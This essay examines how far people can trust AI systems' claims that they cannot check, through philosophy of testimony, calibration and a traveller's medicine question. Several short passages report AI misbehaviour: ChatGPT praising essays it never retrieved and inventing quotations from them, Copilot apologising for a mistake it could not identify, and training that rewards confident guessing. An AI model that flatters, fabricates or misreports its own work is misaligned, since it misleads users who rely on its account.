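# How far to trust what AI systems say when their claims cannot be checked

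## What testimony, trust and calibration mean, and when a claim cannot be checked

People form many of their beliefs by accepting what others tell them, and AI systems now supply a growing share of what people are told. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a Google DeepMind paper by Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), describes large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text to generate text) as taking over work from search engines and giving both personal and highly specialised advice. The person who gets the advice often has no practical way to check it.

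A traveller falls ill in a mountain village with no pharmacist within reach. She takes one medicine every day and has just bought another for a fever. She asks an AI system on her phone whether she can take the two together, and it says she can, at the usual doses. She has no medical training and has to decide tonight.

Should she believe the answer strongly enough to swallow the tablet, or only enough to think it more likely right than wrong? We can also ask what kind of belief this is. Suppose she knows that the system gets nine in ten such questions right, and she is 90% confident in its answer. She may be trusting what the system told her, as she would trust a pharmacist, or she may only be using it as she would use a thermometer.

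### How much people know from testimony

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean telling someone that something is so, in speech or writing, in a way that invites them to believe it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* points out that this doesn't have to happen in a courtroom. A friend who mentions last night's score is giving testimony, and so is a textbook author.

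Without testimony, people would know very little. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady, quoted in an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, observed that many people have never seen a baby born, and that most have not examined the circulation of the blood or the geography of the world for themselves. *Epistemic dependence* (1985), by John Hardwig, opens with a list, which he called virtually endless, of his own beliefs for which he had no evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor.

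A speaker can lie, make a mistake or put something badly, and the hearer often has little to go on except the speaker's word. Whether an AI system can give testimony at all is disputed. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) avoids the question with the phrase "testimony-like inputs", meaning that users may treat fluent answers as things someone has told them, whatever the answers really are. Users run the same risk of being misled either way, and the two classic responses to that risk still apply.

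### Hume's demand and Reid's default

David Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748; 1910 edition), held that our only reason to believe testimony is experience of how often it turns out true, or "our observation of the veracity of human testimony". He wrote that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence", and he meant this almost arithmetically. A hundred favourable cases support only a doubtful expectation if there are fifty unfavourable ones, but a strong expectation if there is just one. Hume thought hearers should be less confident when witnesses contradict each other, are few, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak with too much hesitation or vehemence. He also thought an unlikely story needs a better witness than a likely one. This position is now called reductionism, because it reduces the justification for believing testimony to perception, memory and inference.

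Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, thought this got human nature backwards. In a text of 1764 that appears in *The Philosophy of Reid*, he argued that nature has given people two matching principles, a propensity to speak the truth and a disposition to believe what others tell them. He thought even great liars tell the truth a hundred times for each lie. He concluded that human judgment is "by nature inclined to the side of belief" unless something weighs against it. His best evidence was that children believe nearly everything they are told and adults learn to be choosier. If people learned to believe testimony by reasoning from experience, belief would instead start weak and grow with age. Reid added that without this default, most people could not find reasons to believe a thousandth of what others tell them. His modern followers, called anti-reductionists or non-reductionists, hold that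 a hearer has a right to believe a speaker unless she has some reason to think that what he says is false or unlikely to be true.

The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out a strict reductionism, which requires the hearer to have positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. The standard objection is that this is hard to satisfy. To learn that Alice is reliable, I may need Bill to confirm what she told me, then Carly to vouch for Bill, and so on in a circle or without end. Checking enough facts personally would solve this, but hardly anyone has the time or resources. Many reductionists therefore require only a reason to think that this speaker is reliable on this occasion and on this sort of subject. The standard objection to Reid's side is that it permits gullibility,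 because if the absence of doubt is enough, a reader may believe an anonymous blogger about whom she knows nothing.

Under reductionism, the traveller needs more evidence than she may expect. If she has checked the system's answers on train times and found them right, she has a track record for train times but not for medicines. She may also have read that the system did well on a published medical test, but that is the testers' testimony, and a strict reductionist will want to know what supports it. Nearly everything an ordinary person knows about the accuracy of AI systems comes from other people's testimony.

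Reid's default does not automatically entitle her to believe an AI system, because it came with a claim that speakers have a natural propensity to truth, and nobody can assume that a language model has a counterpart to it. Hume's view has the same difficulty, because he relied on experience of people, who he said mostly incline to truth and feel shame when caught in a falsehood. Reid also allowed that experience should restrain belief. So on either view, an adult who has already seen AI systems give confident wrong answers has reason to ask how often such answers are wrong. The two views disagree about the first-time user who has no experience of how reliable the systems are.

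Several philosophers take positions in between. On one hybrid view, the hearer needs only enough reason that relying on the speaker is not irrational, but the speaker must also be reliable. This view fits the traveller's case fairly well, though it makes her justification depend partly on the system's reliability, which she cannot check from the village.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

To rely on something is to act or reason as if it will perform as expected, which requires no further attitude towards it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the examples of relying on a chair to hold you and on the temperature not to drop twenty degrees. Most philosophers take trust to be reliance "plus some extra factor", a phrase of Katherine Hawley's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* adopts.

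What the extra factor is remains unsettled, but Annette Baier found a useful mark of it. When an alarm clock fails, its owner is disappointed. When a friend who promised to wake her fails, she may feel that he betrayed her, or at least let her down. Baier explained the difference by goodwill, which one expects from the friend and not from the clock. Hawley explained it by commitment. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and someone else eats the leftovers, that person relies on the colleague. Only if the colleague has in some way undertaken to bring the food does a missed lunch become a breach of trust. (The assurance view, on which a speaker gives a reason to believe by taking responsibility for the truth of what she says, belongs to the same family of ideas.)

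Besides thick trust, Paul Faulkner recognises a thinner kind that he calls predictive trust, in which a person relies on someone to do something and believes that he will do it. If he does not, she has made a bad prediction, but he has not betrayed her. The traveller whose confidence in the AI system's answers matches its success rate has at least predictive trust in it.

Engineers use the word "trust" differently again. In *Trust in automation*, a review of how people work with automatic systems, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help achieve someone's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They use "reliance" for the behaviour that often follows, but an operator may trust an autopilot and still not switch it on because she has no time to. This definition does not require goodwill or the possibility of betrayal, so a rise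 in "trust" in a study of this kind may be only a rise in confident expectation.

Trust, in any of these senses, is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing trusted. Either can exist without the other. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, a study of how lay people judge an AI system that classifies skin lesions. They treat trust as a state of the user and trustworthiness as a set of properties of the system, such as competence and reliability. They add that more trust is not better in itself. For example, a patient who comes to trust a poor classifier is worse off than before.

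Both notions also usually apply to particular subjects or tasks. Someone might trust a neighbour to water the plants but not to look after a child. Likewise, the traveller needs to know whether the system is trustworthy about combining medicines, and its skill with train times does not settle that.

### Calibration and resolution

Trust is calibrated when its strength matches how often the source is right on claims of that kind. Lee and See call trust that is too strong overtrust, and trust that is too weak distrust. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted an automatic navigation system that had malfunctioned, and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills distrusted and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

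A credence is a degree of belief, which we can express as a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a person hears 100 claims, gives each a credence, and later learns which were true.

| Credence she gave | Number of claims | How many were true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 20% |

She is calibrated because 80% of the claims she believed with a credence of 0.8 were true, and the other rows match in the same way. No single claim could have shown this, since a claim is either true or false and a credence of 0.8 is compatible with both. In practice the match is less exact, because the share of true claims in a small group can differ from the expected share by chance.

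Now suppose that a second person hears the same 100 claims. He knows only that sources of this kind are right 70% of the time, so he gives every claim a credence of 0.7. Seventy of the 100 are true. He is therefore perfectly calibrated too, and yet he has no idea which 70 they are. What he lacks is resolution, which is how well degrees of confidence separate true claims from false ones. Weather forecasters have long known the problem. A forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day will be reliable, in the technical sense of calibrated, and, as *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) remarks, not very informative. (Formulas exist that score the two qualities together and then separate them.)

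The difference shows when they have to act. Suppose a wrong answer could do harm, so both people act only on claims they believe at 0.85 or more. The woman acts on 40 claims, of which 4 are false. The man acts on none, so he gets no use from the 36 true claims among them. If they lower the threshold to 0.65, she acts on 70 claims, of which 10 are false, and he acts on all 100, of which about 30 are false.

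Forecasts can also have resolution without calibration. According to a forecast guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, even wrong forecasts have resolution if they separate one kind of outcome from another. Someone who announced rain before every dry day and sun before every wet one would be badly calibrated but very useful once listeners learned to reverse her forecasts. A listener who knows a source's record can correct its calibration, but no correction can give resolution to the forecasts of the man who says 0.7 every time, because he gives the same number whatever the outcome.

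Both measures can apply to an AI system as well as to its user. The system may give its answer with a confidence figure, which may or may not be calibrated. The traveller has her own credence, which may differ from that figure.

The right credence also depends on what counts as "claims of that kind". Suppose a system correctly answers 76 of 80 questions about transport and 14 of 20 about medicines. It is right 90% of the time overall, but a credence of 0.9 is too low for its answers about transport (95% right) and much too high for those about medicines (70%). The CAWCR guide warns forecasters about this effect of pooling unlike cases, and recommends dividing them into groups of similar cases that are still large enough to give meaningful results. The traveller should want the figure for medicines, or better still for combinations of medicines, but the narrower she makes the group, the fewer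 tested answers it will contain.

### Five reasons why someone cannot check

Verifying a claim means establishing whether it is true without relying on the source that made it. Someone can verify an AI system's claim about a medicine by ringing a pharmacist, but not by asking the same system "are you sure?" Independent verification can be unavailable for at least five reasons, which call for different remedies.

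Lack of skill is the most familiar reason a person cannot check a claim. Even if the traveller had every relevant journal article, she could not work out the answer, because she could not judge the articles. Someone else can check for her, but then she has to believe that person.

Lack of time or money is different, because the hearer may know how to check the claim. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (Almassi, 2007) describes Hardwig as able to imagine gathering the evidence for some of his beliefs himself, but prevented by the vastness of the world and the limits of time and of one person's intellect. The traveller could reach a town with a pharmacy in a day, but she has a fever tonight.

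Expertise and money do not help anyone check a claim about the future, since nobody can observe the outcome yet. If an AI system forecasts that a river will flood next week, people can check the forecast by waiting, but they usually have to decide whether to leave before then. Unlike with many other claims, people can eventually compare forecasts with what happened and build a record of how accurate the system has been.

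Sometimes a claim could be checked in principle, but somebody prevents this by withholding the grounds for the claim. A bank's system might rate an applicant as likely to default, using data and a method that the bank will not disclose. The applicant cannot check the rating, although the bank's staff or a regulator with the right powers could.

The fifth reason is that only the AI system might have access to some matters. A system can make statements about its own workings, such as what led it to one answer and not another. If it has some access to those workings that outsiders lack, outsiders may have nothing to compare the statement with. It is an open question whether any system has such access, and researchers may find ways to inspect the workings from outside.

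In all five cases there is a correct answer that somebody cannot find out. Some requests for advice have no correct answer. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) discusses recommendations for which objective correctness may be undefined as well as unavailable. An example could be the choice between two good job candidates. Without a correct answer there is no success rate for confidence to match, so calibration in the sense above does not apply.

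### Evidence about the source

Someone who cannot check a claim may still have evidence that bears on it. The earlier Stanford entry makes this point about ordinary conversation, where hearers can seldom confirm what a speaker tells them but may still have evidence about the speaker, the setting and the plausibility of what he said. Similarly, the traveller cannot verify tonight's answer, but she may know how the system has done on questions like hers.

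The traveller can also question the system further. Vardi and Sedoc turned this into a procedure for choices between two options. They asked a model the same question repeatedly, then reworded it or changed the order of the options, then made the situation more specific, and finally moved to broader or related situations. The further the recommendation got through these steps without changing, the higher they graded it. The traveller could do something similar by asking again, naming the medicines in the other order, and then adding her age or an old kidney problem. If the answer changes when she only swaps the order of the names, she has reason to trust it less, even though she hasn't checked whether it is correct.

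Stability is weaker evidence than it may look. In tests on 100 questions, higher grades correlated with greater agreement among independent human judges for all seven models, and the correlation was statistically significant for six. But people can agree on something false, and a model that has learned a common error may repeat it under every rewording.

A record of past answers is more direct evidence, but it can include only claims that somebody could check. Pharmacists can check answers about combining medicines, so a record of those answers helps the traveller judge tonight's answer even without a pharmacist. Flood forecasts can be checked once the weeks they cover have passed. Far fewer of an AI system's statements about its own workings have been checked, if any, and a good record on medicines is a poor reason to trust those statements as much.

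## Philosophical arguments on whether an AI system can give testimony

When a pharmacist tells a traveller that two medicines are safe to take together, the pharmacist intends the traveller to learn something from the statement, believes it, is being honest, and is accountable if it is wrong. Philosophers have treated each of these as part of telling, though seldom all four at once. If an AI system cannot do these things, the same statement from it may not be testimony, and the usual rules for believing testimony may not apply.

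A prior question is whether the sentence on the phone means anything. For Paul Grice and many later philosophers of language, words have meaning because speakers use them with the intention to communicate, so text without such intentions behind it would only look like language. Stone and Stojnić (2026) disagree in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. They separate what a sentence means from what a speaker means by it, and hold that the social conventions of a language can give a sentence its meaning whatever the speaker has in mind. They point out that even critics of chatbots rely on this, because accusing a chatbot of inventing a source assumes that its words could have referred to a real one. On their view, the phone's sentence about the medicines is true or false, which gives the traveller something to believe or doubt but doesn't show that anyone has told her it.

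### Intention, belief, sincerity and answerability

Bell (2026) notes in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that most accounts of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate, and presumes that present AI systems have no such intentions. The requirement may be too strong. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) recalls Jennifer Lackey's example of Sylvia Plath's diaries, which were published after her death. Readers learn from them, although Plath did not write them for readers. Lackey therefore counts a communication as testimony if the speaker reasonably intends to convey the information, or if it is reasonable to take the communication as conveying it. That would seem to include an AI system's answers, but Lackey limits testimony to persons.

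Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded train announcements "fake testimony", but adds that a passenger who discovers the voice is automatic still has the same basis for believing the announcement. The phone's case differs because nobody decided what it would display about these two medicines, whereas somebody at the railway chose the words of the recording.

Whether a language model believes anything depends on what a belief is. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act, and finds that a wide range of philosophical accounts would allow them beliefs. If believing means being disposed to behave and reason in certain ways, a language agent can have beliefs, but if a belief has to play the role that human psychology discovers for it, the agent may not have any, because its internal workings differ so much from a person's. The case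 for belief on the first kind of account is weaker for a system that only answers questions, because its range of behavior is narrower.

Testimony may not require speakers to believe what they say. A pharmacist could read out correct advice from a manual she privately doubts, and her customer would still learn from it. Iizuka (2024) points out in *Taking It Not at Face Value* that Lackey requires the testimony to be reliable but does not require the speaker to know that it is true.

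In 1973 Bernard Williams argued that a machine cannot make assertions in the full sense because it cannot be insincere. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024) take up his argument in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*. According to the argument, a person can say the opposite of what she believes without anything being wrong with her, but a machine that prints something other than what its internal state calls for has broken down. Because the machine cannot choose to lie, it cannot be honest either.

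This fits a language model less well than the machines Williams had in mind. If a user asks a model to play a swindler, it can produce false sentences and then, one message later, list which of them were false. That isn't lying, since the user asked for it, but the model's output differs from the information it holds even though nothing has malfunctioned. Billy Wheeler argued that a testifier must be able to deceive or withhold information, and thought that some machines pass this test. Iizuka doubted that the ChatGPT of the time did.

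It is hard to see how a language model could be held responsible for a mistake. Sanford Goldberg holds that a testifier must be someone we can assess as rational and responsible. He says that when a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, not the computer. A human speaker also risks losing her reputation, and Álvarez and Espinosa regard this risk as part of what makes testimony worth believing.

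A chatbot can still use the words of someone who accepts blame. The paper *beyond bullshit* reproduces an exchange in which a user began by telling Microsoft Copilot that one of its earlier answers had been wrong and had cost them $130. Copilot apologised at once and then asked what the topic had been. People don't want someone who takes responsibility for an error to apologise without knowing what it was.

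### Instrument readings and quasi-testimony

If the phone has not told the traveller anything, perhaps she has read it as she would a gauge. Goldberg calls a belief based on an instrument's read-out an "instrument-based belief". According to Ernest Sosa, as Iizuka summarises him, such a belief is justified only if the instrument is reliable and the user has some reason to assume so, such as a run of good results or other people's word.

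Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller objected that no instrument is perfectly accurate, so by this standard nobody would have a justified belief about the time. Iizuka replies that people who look at a clock believe only that it is about five to two, and that they need the clock to be stable. An owner who knows that a clock always runs ten minutes fast can work out the time, but a clock that is five minutes slow today and four hours fast tomorrow is useless.

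Freiman's larger complaint is that philosophical accounts of instruments leave out the content that a conversational system puts into words. Philosophers developed these accounts for needles, dials and indicator lights, to cover whether the device is reliable and whether the user reads it properly. The answer the traveller receives includes a condition about usual doses, and she can ask what "usual" means, which she could not do with a thermometer. Freiman therefore proposed a category of technology-based belief, for beliefs that come from a non-human source but reach the user as sentences. He and Miller had also used the term "quasi-testimony" for such output, without developing it far.

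In a 2024 paper, Freiman defined "AI-testimony" as output that states a proposition or lets the hearer infer one, that an AI system generated with no other person directly involved, and that the hearer experiences much as she would experience a human telling her the same thing. If her phone reads out a text message from her brother, that is not AI-testimony, because her brother composed it. For the hearer to gain knowledge, the definition adds only that the proposition must be true. Read strictly, this requirement is too weak, because a system that guessed would give her knowledge whenever it guessed right.

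Álvarez and Espinosa reject the term "quasi-testimony" because they see testimony as an institution that makes sense only among people who hold one another to social norms. They accept, however, that audiences may treat AI output as testimony in practice. Bell's objection is more practical: revised concepts and new labels do little to settle when anyone should believe an AI system. Bell would keep the ordinary concept and treat the system as if it were a human testifier, much as scientists use models, but carry over only the conclusions that rest on features the two share. The traveller could ask how far she would believe a stranger who had answered nine in ten such questions correctly, leaving out any trust based on the stranger being ashamed to be wrong.

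### Chatbot talk as make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, accepts that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless and argues that users engage with it through make-believe. The idea comes from Kendall Walton's theory of fiction. Children at a pretend tea party may use leaves as cups, and if the wind blows a leaf away, a cup is lost in the game. A chatbot's text is a similar prop, and when it appears on the screen, the user is supposed to imagine that a character has said something.

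People can learn real facts through make-believe. Someone who hears that Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot imagines a boot and finds out where the town is. Mallory thinks people use pocket calculators similarly. They treat the marks on the display as answers without supposing that the calculator knows arithmetic, and they gain knowledge because the marks reliably match the correct sums. A Ouija board can support the same kind of game, but nobody learns anything about medicines from it. So on this view, too, the traveller needs to know how reliable the system is.

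Mallory's main argument is that if chatbot text means nothing, users who sincerely think it does are deluded on an enormous scale, and that pretence is a better explanation. The usual example is Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, who asked him to leave the room while she typed to ELIZA, the chatbot he built in the 1960s. Mallory finds it more plausible that she was playing along. But if Stone and Stojnić are right that the sentences have their ordinary meanings, users who read them that way are neither deluded nor pretending.

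Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, object that users deny they are pretending. They add that pretence takes effort, so people stop after a while, and that people who are pretending can change the rules. When a stick breaks in a sword fight, the children can decide whether the sword has broken too, but users don't decide that "yes" on the phone means something else today. Mallory can answer that the traveller takes the claim out of the game and into real life, as people do when they use the "Italian boot" to say where a town is. But the traveller then swallows the tablet because she really believes the claim, and the make-believe explains at most how she came to believe it.

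### Cappelen and Dever's case for full speech acts

Cappelen and Dever themselves hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, which makes assertions, knows things and has goals. They start from what any user can observe. If someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers that it is Paris. From there they argue by steps:

- Whatever reliably and correctly answers questions on a topic knows things about that topic, and whatever knows things also believes them.
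- Answering is a speech act, and a speech act is an action.
- Actions require intentions, and intentions bring goals.

Some critics say that a language model is "just" predicting text. Cappelen and Dever reply that a hundred-dollar bill is dyed fibre and is still worth a hundred dollars. In response to the point that language models make absurd mistakes, they observe that people are often irrational too, and nobody concludes from this that people have no minds.

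The weak point of the argument is its starting observation that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. Someone who doubts that ChatGPT has a mind will also doubt that it understands the question, and will say that it only produces text that happens to answer it. Cappelen and Dever respond that hundreds of millions of users judge that it understands them, even though they know it is a machine. But people also describe simpler machines in human terms. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), an earlier book by the two philosophers, was more cautious. It granted that ordinary speech is full of false human-centred descriptions of calculators, and it did not claim to prove conclusively that any AI system performs speech acts. It did distinguish AI systems from calculators, because describing the circuits explains what we want to know about a calculator but explains little about what a complex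 AI system does.

At UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), Yunlong Cao argued that experts can in principle verify any computer algorithm by going through its steps, so the algorithm is the best explanation of the output and mental explanations are unnecessary. At the same conference, Peter Graham examined Cappelen and Dever's position in a talk called "Did Claude Tell You That?". In his abstract, he distinguishes their prima facie case from their argument but gives no verdict on either. The distinction is useful because chatbots' seeming to answer us could be some evidence of speech acts even if the argument from answers to goals fails at some step.

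If Cappelen and Dever are right, the AI system believes what it asserts to the traveller, but it may still be wrong about her medicines. They acknowledge that such minds might be full of misinformation.

### How the user takes the output

Iizuka thinks the debate has focused too much on the machine and too little on the person using it. He classifies a belief by whether the user takes the output at face value. A user who believes what a sentence states regards the system as a testifier, while one who infers something different from it regards the system as an instrument. For example, when Iizuka had ChatGPT translate philosophy into Japanese, it often chose the wrong words for "reliabilism" and "defeat", but the errors formed patterns, and a translator who knew them could infer the right words.

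People can also treat human speakers this way. In a well-known anecdote, the investor Joseph Kennedy decided to sell his stocks after hearing a shoeshine boy recommend buying them. Iizuka thinks treating a person this way can be disrespectful, but that doing so with a chatbot is harmless and also easier, because users can repeat a question with small changes and share the quirks they find.

A user who takes outputs at face value can still believe some and ignore others. Iizuka models this with two numbers. Let *a* be the probability that an output is true, and *b* the probability that the user judges it correctly, whether it is true or false. Then the probability that an output she believes is true is

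*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.9, the formula gives about 0.93, so a good judge can get good beliefs from a mediocre source. The traveller is not a good judge of pharmacology. If she does no better than chance, *b* is 0.5 and the result is 0.6, the system's own success rate. If the false answers tend to be the convincing ones and *b* drops to 0.4, the result is 0.5, which is worse than if she had accepted every answer.

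A traveller whose confidence matches the system's record falls between Iizuka's two categories. She accepts the sentence on the screen, as she would accept a person's testimony, but she bases the strength of her belief on the system's known error rate, as she would with an instrument.

### Greco's four models and Mark's indirect reports

John Greco, also speaking at the UC Irvine conference, compared four models of how people gain knowledge from generative AI: the external instrument, the artificial agent, the extended agent and the group agent. He suggested that different models might work best for different technologies.

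Going by their names, the traveller's case would look different under each model. If the system is an external instrument, she needs grounds for thinking that its answers about medicines are reliable. If it is an artificial agent, the competence behind the answer belongs to the system, and she gets knowledge from it much as she would from a pharmacist. An extended agent would be the traveller and the system together, with the phone serving as part of her thinking, as a notebook might for someone with a poor memory. That fits a feverish traveller less well than a doctor who uses the system daily and knows where it goes wrong. A group agent might include the company that built and tested the system, so the answer would resemble a statement from an institution. It is harder to include the pharmacists whose writings were in the training data, since they never agreed to advise anyone through the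 system.

Ted Mark's proposal gives those pharmacists a different part. He argued that a language model can, at least in theory, reliably produce indirect reports, meaning reports of what some speaker would say in response to a prompt. A user is justified in believing a proposition on the basis of the output if four conditions hold:

1. The speaker is an authority on the subject.
2. There is an utterance in which the speaker asserts the proposition.
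3. The model reliably reports the content of that assertion.
4. The user justifiably believes that the model is a reliable reporter of it.

For the traveller, the speaker might be whoever wrote a handbook on drug interactions. If the handbook states that her two medicines are safe together, and the system reliably passes on such statements, she needs only good reason to believe that it does. But if no authority has ever written about this pair, the system has no assertion to report. It might still reach the right answer by combining what is known about each medicine, but Mark's conditions require an actual utterance, so it is not enough that an expert would say the same thing. The traveller cannot tell from a bare "yes" whether such an utterance exists. A reference to the page in the handbook would help her and give somebody else something to check.

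### The charge of bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for what people say without caring whether it is true, unlike liars, who keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Emma Borg, whom Cappelen and Dever quote, makes a similar complaint about language models. She thinks their outputs are meaningful but are not assertions, because they follow a norm of plausibility rather than truth.

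Some behaviour fits the charge very well. Stone and Stojnić describe how the writer Amanda Guinzburg sent ChatGPT links to her essays in 2025. ChatGPT praised the essays lavishly without having retrieved them, and when she asked whether it was really reading them, it quoted lines she had never written. Stone and Stojnić connect such flattery with training on human preferences, since raters often prefer an answer that convincingly supports a mistaken user to one that disappoints them.

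Cappelen and Dever reply that a model can acquire the aim of truth from its training. Most of the people who wrote the training text were trying to say true things, and training keeps the settings that score well on that text, much as natural selection kept hearts that circulated blood. This argument does not establish their conclusion, because settings score well by matching the text, including its mistakes, and a common falsehood may score better than an unfamiliar truth.

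Developers can also reward truth directly, but the effect depends on the scoring. Suppose they train a model on questions with known answers, giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining, so it learns to guess. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, a model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average by answering, which is above zero only when *p* is more than 0.75. This scoring favours a model that answers when it is likely to be right and declines otherwise, though how often real models decline when they should has to be measured. It would be odd to call such a model's answers indifferent to truth, because whether it answers depends on how likely the answer is to be true.

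Not caring about truth isn't enough to make a model's claims bullshit. A thermometer doesn't care about the temperature, and nobody calls its readings bullshit. Frankfurt used "bullshit" to describe a speaker's attitude, so a critic who thinks that AI systems have no attitudes cannot apply the word to them literally. The more serious worry is that developers can reward accuracy only where they know the right answers. A model might learn to decline doubtful questions about medicines but keep giving confident, unfounded answers on matters where nobody could check them during training.

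### Who answers for error, and what justifies belief

Calling the answer testimony or a reading doesn't change how safe the traveller's tablet is, but the label matters more if the answer makes her ill. If the system is an instrument, she will hold responsible the people who built it, the company that offered it to the public, and perhaps herself. Freiman wants to trace responsibility back to people and institutions for AI-testimony too. He admits that this runs into the problem of "many hands", where it can be hard to say who is to blame because many people have contributed to a product.

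If an AI system were a testifier in the full sense, it might itself be to blame when it says something false. But it has no savings or licence to lose, and the company that provides it could try to avoid responsibility by blaming the system. This might not work, since a pharmacy may have to answer for its staff's bad advice even though the staff are testifiers themselves.

The label also affects what the traveller needs in order to believe the answer. If the answer is an instrument reading, she needs some evidence that the instrument is reliable. She can rely on Reid's default, or on the assurance view that Richard Moran defends, only if the answer is testimony. Knowledge may require more in either case. Nikolaj Pedersen argued at the UC Irvine conference that many true beliefs based on AI are not knowledge because they are not safe, meaning roughly that they could too easily have been false.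 His example was image classifiers that misclassify an image when someone changes a few pixels in ways no human eye can see.

If a traveller has good figures for the system's accuracy on medicines, they support believing its answer whether she thinks of the system as a witness or as a measuring instrument. She does not need Reid's default trust in testimony or anyone's assurance. For a first-time user without such figures, the right to believe the answer may depend on whether it counts as testimony.

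## Philosophical arguments on whether calibrated trust is still trust in a speaker

Suppose the traveller finds a pharmacist after all. He tells her the two medicines are safe together, and since she knows he gets nine in ten such questions right, she is 90% confident that they are. A pharmacist can clearly tell people things, but several philosophers would say that she has not trusted him, and perhaps has not even believed him, because she has only read him like an instrument. If they are right, calibrated trust is not trust even between two people, so it makes sense to consider the human case before returning to the phone.

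### The thermometer objection

Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, separates believing a speaker from believing a statement. If a man croaks that he has a sore throat, his listener may believe the statement because of the croak. She isn't taking his word for it, since she would have reached the same conclusion if he had croaked something unrelated. Moran develops Angus Ross's idea that when someone tells us something, they give us a reason to believe it that is essentially different in kind from ordinary evidence.

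The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with an example from Kant. If I pack a suitcase in front of you, you can work out that I am leaving, but if I say "I am leaving town", I invite you to believe me, and I take responsibility for the truth of what I say.

A hearer who relies on track records seems to treat what a speaker says as evidence, just as she might treat the sight of him packing a suitcase as evidence that he is leaving. A traveller might reason that her pharmacist has said the medicines are safe, that what he says about medicines is true nine times in ten, and that they are therefore probably safe. She could reason in the same way about the reading on a dial. Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, writes that a hearer who calculates how likely a speaker is to be truthful is "precisely not trusting her" and is treating her "like a good thermometer",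 an image Hieronymi takes from Moran.

Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, uses the term "truth-gauge" for a speaker whom people believe only because they have evidence that she is reliable. He objects that, on the reductionist view, it is reasonable to take a speaker at her word only when there is no need to, since a hearer with good evidence of her reliability can ignore the fact that she is addressing him. To show why being addressed matters, he imagines a woman who tells a man that it is noon. The man slights her if he thinks this gives him no reason to believe it. If he only overhears her telling someone else, he can ignore it without slighting anyone. He can also doubt what she tells him without slighting her if he has seen her bang her watch against a lamp-post, because he is doubting the watch rather than her.

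People sometimes avoid telling someone a thing they want that person to believe. In another of Hinchman's examples, Stephen wants Anna to realise that she was cruel to her mother, but he knows that an accusation will start a row, so he muses, as if to himself, that her mother looked sad and that some of what he heard sounded unkind. Anna learns what he thinks, but he has not invited her to take his word for it, and she has less right to demand that he justify himself. If telling people things were only a way to give them evidence of one's beliefs, it would hardly matter whether Stephen told Anna or mused in front of her.

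Faulkner (2020), in *Testimony and Trust*, adds the case of a hearer who trusts a speaker to tell her the truth, then finds out that he made a wild guess that happened to be right. Her belief is true and she has come to no harm, but she still feels let down. A stopped clock that happens to show the right time does not let anyone down in this way. And if the traveller relied only on the pharmacist's track record, it is hard to see what she could complain of on finding out that he was a very good guesser.

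### How a free assurance could give a reason to believe

The objection works only if speakers offer a reason to believe them beyond their track record. Faulkner explains how such a reason could arise, using two cases from Paul Grice. In one, you show Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X. In the other, you draw him a picture of the same scene. The photograph would inform Mr X even if he found it lying about. The drawing can inform him only if he recognises that you want him to believe the scene happened and treats that as a reason to believe it.

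It isn't obvious why a speaker's wanting us to believe something should give us a reason to believe it, since people want us to believe all sorts of things. Moran's answer is that a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, and so gives the listener an assurance. The speaker has to do this freely. *Telling as Joint Action* (Lawlor, 2019) quotes a passage from Moran's later book about words a person utters only because of electrical stimulation of the brain. We might learn something from those words, but we would not be depending on anyone who meant to give us a reason.

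Liars and fools give assurances too, so an assurance alone is not enough reason to believe a speaker. Faulkner thinks trust supplies what is missing, because a hearer who trusts the speaker sees his assurance as genuine and believes him for that reason. She does not first have to collect evidence that he is honest.

Schmitt, in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, grants that people give and accept assurances all the time, but doubts that this gives anyone a reason to think that something is true. He compares an invitation to trust with an invitation to dinner. Accepting the dinner invitation gives you a reason to go, but the drawbacks or risks of going can outweigh it. Suppose that you accept my invitation to trust me, and a third person threatens to hurt you if you do. The threat can outweigh your reason to do as you agreed, but it does not change the evidence for what I said. So the reason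 you got by accepting my invitation does not bear on whether what I said is true.

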